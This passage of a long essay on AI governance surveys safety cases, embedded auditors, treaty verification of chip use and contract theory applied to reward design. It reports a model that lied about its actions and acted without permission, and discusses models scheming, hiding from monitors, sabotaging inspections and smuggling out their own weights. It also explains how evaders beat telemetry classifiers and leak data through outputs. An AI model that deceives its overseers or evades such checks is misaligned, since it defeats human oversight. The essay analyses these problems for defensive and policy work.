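OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, which means that if one layer fails, others should still prevent or limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 10% chance of attempting something seriously harmful during the run, that containment then has a 5% chance of failing, and that the monitors have a 10% chance of missing it. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also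 be clever enough to hide from the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the cases in which containment fails, the risk is five times higher, or 1 in 400, even though each layer performs as well as before when tested alone.

A developer could easily write a persuasive safety case by testing each of three layers of safeguards separately and multiplying the results. A reader with no technical background would probably accept this, but an alignment researcher would be more likely to ask what could defeat all three at once.

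Theory can provide another kind of support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which copies of a model argue for competing answers and a judge rewards the better argument. The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that at such an equilibrium the system errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases, that its error rate will stay at or below ε while people use it, and that an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

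The argument also assumes that the human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Mathematics can help connect the equilibrium to the error rate, but whether that rate leads to acceptable outcomes depends on where people use the system. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for a system that drafts notes for people to check, and intolerable for one that could do irreversible damage with a single mistake. Anyone who claims that the outcomes will be acceptable therefore has to know about the setting as well as the model.

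Nobody has yet completed an argument of this kind that they themselves consider strong. In *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, researchers from several safety organisations sketch how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They admit that the sketch lacks crucial details that a strong safety case would need.

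### Who decides, and what counts as harm

OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision to senior managers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include the head or vice-president of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for the safety case and for any incidents, which would affect their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

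The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of having several vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management. This makes sense because several vetoes add little if the managers who hold them all trust the same tests and face the same deadline. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees them.

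Decision-makers also need to agree on which harms the safety case must rule out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while the thresholds in California's SB 53 are far lower. A safety case could therefore succeed under OpenAI's definition without ruling out an accident many times larger than the law's minimum.

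OpenAI covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses catastrophic risks as California defines them and systemic risks as the EU defines them. It applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to models in internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around oversight. The safety case for a training run covers an earlier period, when the model may already be dangerous but much less of the company's legal documentation applies to it.

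### From findings to decisions

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of alignment evidence stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train future models from the same base model.

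This decision shows that a company can cancel a planned launch because of alignment test results, but it was probably an easy decision. A model that lies to its users about what it has done is a bad product as well as a safety problem, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. It would be harder to cancel a model that customers love and that does badly only on tests of whether it would resist oversight.

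If each model only has to be about as honest as its predecessor, an error in judging the first model carries over to all the later ones, and small declines within the margin of error could add up. A fixed standard would avoid these problems, but someone would have to decide how much deception is acceptable.

OpenAI has also changed its training plans because of such evidence. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to collect more evidence of alignment. It did not say in the announcement how much evidence would be enough. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a security incident.

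A developer that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic changed its policy on pausing in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

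The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. The argument against it is that the promise to pause now lapses in a close race, when the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests it would do the most good. Both arguments could be right, in which case no company can solve the problem by changing its own policy.

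In December, OpenAI proposed a shared standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed level of capability. The first proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The company argues that common rules would let developers take precautions without falling behind rivals.

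OpenAI would set these levels using other evaluations together with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it throughout training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the levels or what governments would do.

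### Letting outsiders check

In most of these examples, the company that wants to train or release the model also writes the argument, chooses the evidence and makes the decision. An outside auditor could help, but how much they could help depends on what they can see.

| Level of access | What the auditor can examine | What this could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The behaviour of the finished model | Whether it misbehaves in tests |
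| Model internals | Its parameters and internal activity | Whether it recognises tests or conceals something |
| Training and monitoring records | Checkpoints, training data, past alerts | Whether training rewarded misbehaviour, and whether the model has attempted any |
| Employee level | Staff, internal messages, decisions as people make them | Whether the company follows its own rules |

Most outside evaluations have used the lower levels of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper listed by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that placing assessors inside a company lets them work more deeply and flexibly on risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. Its authors include Reuel and Casper.

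Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. As Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the promise was for employee-level access.

OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers.

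Apollo's plan is itself close to a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, finding no attempts in the records would prove little, and clean test results would be less convincing.

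The publication terms are better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's findings, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

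Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives the assessors no access to its internal chat and limits whom they can speak to, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed.

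Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think this structure would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They are informed, but they also have a grievance. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Whoever is right, the episode may make other employees more guarded with assessors, who need candid answers to judge how a company makes decisions.

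### Private regulators with public licences

Even a good auditor has a conflict of interest when the company chooses it, pays it and can end the contract. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to limit this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods, and any that failed to achieve the required outcomes would lose their licence.

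The proposal would suit a merged field because a successful private regulator would need to employ both machine-learning researchers to invent checks and lawyers to turn them into rules. It would also spare the government from writing detailed technical requirements that soon go out of date.

The main difficulty is that developers would like to hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark would deter leniency by threatening regulators with the loss of their licences, but this works best when failures are frequent enough to count. A government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' accident rates, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a bad regulator's clients each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With four clients over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The government would probably see a perfect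 record and renew the licence. To judge regulators before a disaster, it would have to examine how they work, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

California legislators have considered parts of this design. Under an early version of SB 813, from 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but a poor certificate could protect a careless company from lawsuits by people it harmed. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct.

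### What companies have to do and what they choose to do

The binding rules cover less of this process than the voluntary ones. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get a safety case approved before training a model. OpenAI's pauses, vetoes and embedded assessors go further than these laws, but the company could withdraw them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a wider scope but no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as a way of meeting the accord. This shows that a voluntary promise can have some effect within two months. It also shows the weakness of such promises, because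 OpenAI decided for itself how much access was enough.

AISI has taken a similar approach in the UK. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Such voluntary standards may become binding if a legislature refers to them in law or a court treats them as the measure of reasonable care.

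Some people want safeguards to be mandatory from the start. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for the United States, would have government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as in federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards. OpenAI itself supports mandatory national rules linked to capability, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

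The most important difference between these schemes is what a dissatisfied examiner can do. An assessor under contract can publish a critical report if the terms allow it, while an examiner with legal powers could demand the missing records or stop the training run. The technical work would be nearly the same in both cases, but only the examiner with legal powers could rely on getting the evidence.

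### When evidence reassures without informing

The main objection to safety cases is that they may reassure people without informing them. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that someone assigned to argue that a system is safe has a motive to find such an argument. Older industries have had this problem. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

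Similar worries apply to AI companies. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October essay that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks new rules are not enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz raises the more technical concern that a list of known risks may leave out the one that matters.

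Suppose 10% of planned runs are unsafe, and a company's staff produce a favourable safety case for 95% of the safe runs and 90% of the unsafe ones. After reading a favourable case, a manager should lower the estimated risk only from 10% to about 9.5%, however long and detailed the document is. If outside examiners rejected half of the favourable cases for unsafe runs and none of those for safe runs, a case that passed their review would lower the risk to 5%. The value of the evidence depends on how often an unsafe run would fail to get a favourable case, and a reader can't learn that from the document alone.

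The best reply is that people make these decisions anyway, and without a safety case they rely on unwritten assumptions. A written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Anyone who reads Apollo's four claims, for example, can see how much depends on the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and says writing safety cases improved his own understanding of how to reduce the risks.

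This reply is convincing only if an unfavourable result can stop the work. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed training runs are some evidence that it can, at least at one company in the months after a serious incident. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety cases their managers have rejected and why. A company that never rejects one might be exceptionally careful, or it might be writing cases that cannot fail. An assessor with employee-level access could find out which.

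## Checking how chips are used and what is trained

OpenAI agreed to let the assessors in, but a government that wants to know how a rival government is using its chips doesn't have the rival's permission to look.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their AI development under a treaty unless they can check that others are doing the same. A country that holds back while rivals carry on may fall behind and still face the danger. For example, one country's caution does little good if another carelessly builds a system that would help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. Mauricio Baker, the lead author, had asked engineers to take up this kind of work three years earlier.

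Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. An inspector must confirm that an operator's declared models and outputs came from the declared work, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a risk evaluation. The inspector must also confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. An operator who wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so all four must be hard to evade.

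In July 2026, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had six papers on such problems at a workshop in Seoul. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Peter Barnett warns in one of them that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait while chips spread and algorithms improve. The other five are about ways to check compliance or evade it.

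### Telling training from other work

An agreement might ban large training runs but let companies keep running the models they already have. Inspectors would then need to know whether a chip is training a model or running one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a program can tell the difference from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfers. The program takes the readings once a second and does not access the model or its data.

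Training leaves a physical trace because it takes about three times as much computation as running a model on the same text. To run the model, a chip passes each token through the network once. To train it, the chip must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including training, ordinary use of models, and unrelated work such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified the work correctly 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and refitted the classifier to catch them. Some disguises diluted a little training with a lot of ordinary use, and others imitated cryptocurrency mining.

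To test how well the classifier handled new disguises, the researchers refitted it without one family of disguises and tested it on that family. Its average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding attacks by someone who knew how the classifier worked. It caught only 43 to 87% of those attacks. In one such attack, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy put the probability of training above 30%.

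Even the headline result would give inspectors many false alarms. The classifier detected 98.9% of training but also flagged 3.1% of other work. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 monitored chips are secretly used for training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them and about 300 chips doing other work, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Inspectors could wait for repeated alarms, which would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier mistook the same harmless program for training every time.

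An earlier MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), noted that previous tests of such classifiers had not involved an adversary. Rahman and Tajdari have since run tests that do, but they invented both the disguises and the defence, and they used machines with at most eight chips. A determined government might also accept inefficiency that a company wouldn't. In the survey's example, an operator slows training until the chips look as lightly used as they do when running a model. This could double the time or the number of chips needed.

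Reinforcement learning could be harder to classify because a model has to produce many attempts before it learns from them, so the chips spend much of their time running the model rather than training it. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs has no category for this method, although OpenAI wants safety documents for this kind of training.

All of these results also assume that the readings have not been falsified. An operator who controls the software could report false ones, so a working system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them. Two later papers, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), use physical signals instead, which inspectors might be able to measure without relying on the chip's report.

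### Recording what enters and leaves

If inspectors miss a secret training run, the operator may still have to move the model out of the data centre to use it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.

The device first overwrites parts of each message where an operator could hide information, such as arbitrary numbers in its header. The new numbers must be random, and neither side trusts the other to choose them. So each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. It then holds the messages briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, since an operator could also hide information in the gaps between messages.

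The device also calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data is altered and cannot be turned back into the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspector later challenges a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

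This is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's outputs. Small rounding differences can change which word a model produces next, and an operator could choose among the plausible words to encode a hidden message. Existing checks limit this to about 0.1 bits per token. But 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures to send a code could leak only about 1,000 bits a day. The device does not block other channels, such as radio signals or power lines, so inspectors would also have to monitor the building.

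### Re-running outputs exactly

Running the same model on the same input often gives different results, so an inspector can't conclude that an output was doctored just because a rerun doesn't match it. The results differ because chips round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. If a chip kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions depends partly on how many requests the chip processes together.

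*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this variation is usually predictable if the operator records the chip type, the exact model parameters, how the work is split across chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. When these stayed the same, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

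Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so that an inspector doesn't need the operator's hardware. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model. MIRI reports that this work won the workshop's best paper award.

The experiments covered only NVIDIA chips. The program handles only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while most frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token. It also covers running a model but not training one, where numbers can be added in an unpredictable order at several stages.

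Some newer software gives the same output for a request no matter how many others the chip processes with it. This makes it easier to check declared requests by re-running them, but it would also let an operator add undeclared requests to a batch without changing the declared outputs. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size, a clause that diplomats are unlikely to think of without technical help.

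### Spot checks and the missing part of the log

Inspectors only need to re-run a random sample of outputs. Suppose 1% of the outputs in the operator's log are false, and an inspector re-runs 300 of them at random. By the same arithmetic as for clean safety tests, the chance of catching at least one false output is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is the same whether the log contains a million outputs or a trillion. Cankaya therefore estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check even a very large operator.

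Rarer cheating requires more checks. If 0.1% of the outputs are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and a 96% chance requires about 3,200 checks. If an operator could achieve its aim by falsifying one output in a million, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it.

The calculation applies only to outputs in the log. If an operator leaves out a fifth of its work and records the rest honestly, every check will pass, and re-running 300,000 outputs instead of 300 would not help. The operator must also commit to the log before it learns which entries the inspector will choose, or it could correct those entries before they are checked. The gateway's hashes would provide that commitment, and they would cover all traffic crossing the boundary. But a secret training run might send nothing across the boundary until it was finished.

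To find such a run, inspectors could compare the work in the log with the work the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that total with sensors such as power meters. If a data centre has 100,000 busy chips and the log accounts for only 80,000, the operator would need to explain what the other 20,000 were doing. But the estimate would have a margin of error, and at 5% the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues already count thousands of chips working for months as large-scale.

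### Training across thousands of small sites

These methods work only in data centres that inspectors know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could keep every site too small to require reporting.

Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them close together. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of the model for several steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes over the internet. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments, assuming an ordinary 100-megabit connection, up to about two years of training, and no more computing power per site than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. The 16-chip cap is the reporting limit in a draft treaty from MIRI, the strictest in the literature.

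| Compute reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, with under $4 billion of hardware and no site that had to register. But each site has little memory, so the developer would have to train a small model for far too long, and the result would be much worse than that much compute would normally produce. A single well-designed data centre could make an equally good model with about a fifth of the compute, roughly what Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models is hard to reconcile with this figure. Better algorithms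 since GPT-4 would help, but developers with large data centres can use them too.

The results for the largest runs are also uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest run in the table. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find enough good training data. The results for the lower thresholds need much less extrapolation, and they are more worrying because many organisations can afford $31 million.

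Rahman recommends a register of chips with checks on their location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a limit on memory as well as compute. Financial investigators could also help, because the 10²⁶ run would take about 75,000 H100s and a private company would find it hard to hide a purchase of that size. The company would also need people to install and maintain thousands of sites, and any of them might report it. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work much less well against a state. Rahman rejects slowing internet connections, because that would burden everybody, and monitoring traffic, which would probably fail because the sites could encrypt and disguise it.

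The memory limit would close a loophole. A site with 50 older A100 chips stays below the compute limit but has about three times the memory of 16 H100s, so it can train a larger model. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. But the memory limit wouldn't affect the $3.8 billion run in the table, because each of its sites has exactly 16 H100s. Location checks would be more useful for that run, but current chips don't support them, and engineers can't add them to many of the chips already in use.

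*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more general objection by Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He says that governing it would require total government control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic. Judging by Rahman's numbers, this seems too pessimistic for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since few organisations could buy 75,000 specialised chips unnoticed. Mueller's objection is much stronger for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a developer could exceed with two sites and $1.6 million.

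### Limits on research

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, so a treaty that limited only chips would gradually lose its effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments enforce a ban on some AI research, but does not specify which research they should ban.

Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a large data centre. Inspectors could check the code of every training run on monitored clusters for methods that nobody knew before the ban. An AI reviewer could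 read the code first and pass only suspicious parts to a person.

Scher also relies on information from people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The precedent for short-notice inspections is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand one at any site, but none has ever done so.

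Scher ranks the mechanisms informally and tests none of them. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, and AI progress may make it worse. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, so inspectors will have few potential whistleblowers.

### What people have built and what they have only designed

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside AI chips, the second uses devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and the third uses sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so an operator would have to defeat all six to cheat.

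Methods from MIRI's papers fit into several layers. The telemetry classifier could use the security features in the first layer, the gateway is a kind of network tap, and re-running helps inspectors interpret evidence from taps and sensors. A flaw in re-running could therefore weaken two layers, so the layers are not fully independent. Similarly, a government that intimidates its AI workers would undermine both whistleblowing and interviews.

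Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes them in a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the main components as a guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to prevent tampering. Such hardware could block forbidden work, whereas the gateway only leaves evidence for later. But both sides would have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to avoid the need for such trust, citing a survey that found no single technique could rule out sabotage by a capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture.

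| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | A working classifier, tested on up to eight chips at a time | Chips with tamper-resistant readings |
| Gateway | A design and a partial software simulation | A physical device and attacks on it by outside experts |
| Exact re-running | A working program for a small dense model on NVIDIA chips | Support for most frontier models and for training |
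| FlexHEGs | Published designs | In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures as an open problem |
| Location checks | Proposals | Support in current chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Established programmes in finance | Programmes for secret training runs |

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly. The chip-based methods would give better evidence about what a data centre was doing, but Baker and colleagues expect determined operators to get around them until engineers have made substantial progress. If governments signed a treaty soon, they would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and interviews at first.

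### Surveillance

Monitoring hardware could help governments spy on ordinary users, as Reuel and colleagues warned. Baker and colleagues also accept that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Scher adds the risks of political repression and suppression of legitimate research.

Supporters reply that inspectors can learn what they need without seeing private information. The telemetry classifier uses only physical readings, and the gateway gives inspectors hashes. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to uses involving thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

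This is a good answer for most checks on chips, because nobody can read a conversation from a chip's temperature, but it isn't complete. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Their own readings, taken once a second, probably reveal much less. False alarms also matter, because an inspector who gets one will want to look more closely at an innocent customer's work.

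Methods for checking limits on research are much weaker. One of Scher's mechanisms would apply classifiers to every prompt and output on monitored chips, and it would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters. Others would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices or make researchers submit papers to the authorities before publication. With automated review, people would read less of this material, but the software would still process all of it, and whoever controlled the software could change what it looked for.

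Pressure to monitor smaller sites is also likely. Baker and colleagues envisage a threshold of thousands of chips, while MIRI's draft treaty sets one at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Inspectors have reason to prefer the lower figure because training can be distributed across sites, and they will have reason to lower it further as algorithms improve. Rahman's limits would still exempt ordinary research servers with eight chips. A privacy safeguard that depends on a high threshold will protect fewer people if governments later reduce the threshold.

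### Where alignment expertise comes in

Most of this work needs people from outside alignment research. Cryptographers and network engineers could build the gateway, and hardware security specialists could protect the chips' readings. Re-running a computation exactly requires detailed knowledge of computer arithmetic. Building the telemetry classifier required machine-learning skills, but not an understanding of how models acquire goals. Investigators and intelligence officers would look for hidden sites.

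Alignment researchers matter most for one of the four checks, whether a declared model has the properties the rules require. Baker and colleagues treat designing good evaluations as a separate problem from verification. They point out that an inspector with perfect tests could still be unable to run them confidentially, or not know about a hidden model that needed testing. This suggests that alignment researchers could design the deception test while verification engineers make sure it runs on the real model.

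That division becomes harder to maintain when inspectors use AI themselves. Scher warns that an AI code reviewer might be jailbroken (given an input that gets around its safeguards) or try to sabotage the inspection. A rule that let chips run only approved models would require evidence that those models couldn't do banned research, but current evaluations can't reliably establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If automated review is as important as Scher expects, a treaty restricting dangerous AI would depend partly on inspectors having AI they could trust.

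Some of the tools could also be useful for both purposes. Cankaya and colleagues compare an operator who sends secret messages from a monitored cluster to an insider threat. AI control researchers face a similar problem when the insider is the model. Blocking hidden messages in its outputs might help stop it from smuggling out a copy of itself. People working on treaties and people working on control could reasonably share this research. But a field that merged only alignment and governance would still have to recruit most of its verification engineers from hardware security and cryptography.

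## Building law and institutions into AI systems

So far, law has mostly meant rules for the people who build and run AI. Developers can also use ideas from law and economics to design the systems themselves, so that a model can identify what a court or a community would condemn, or is penalised when it breaks a rule. This work needs people from both governance and technical alignment, because a lawyer can explain how an institution gets people to follow rules but usually can't tell whether a machine would respond the same way.

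### Rewards and contracts have the same gaps

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the basic argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare an AI system's reward function, which scores everything the system might do, to a worker's contract. The economist's ideal is a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation.

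Real contracts fall far short of this. Suppose someone agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but they left these exceptions out of the agreement.

People who design rewards leave gaps for many of the same reasons as people who write contracts. They can't think of every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Just as a contract can't depend on facts that a court can't verify, a reward can't depend on something that no known method can teach a system to recognise. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect that they or a judge will know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

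Economists have worked out how to make the best of an incomplete contract. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to weaken the incentive for that part. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, developers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for accommodating other drivers, so the car may drive better with a weaker reward for speed.

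Another result suggests giving a worker a stake in the whole business when the decisions that matter most are ones the contract doesn't cover. Google's photo-tagging system once labelled black people as gorillas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that such a system might also be rewarded for the size of the network or penalised for bad publicity, since a mistake like that would shrink the network and attract bad publicity. The system would then take into account more of what people care about, but it would also acquire the company's incentives, including any incentive to keep people online longer than is good for them.

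### Walking around the vase

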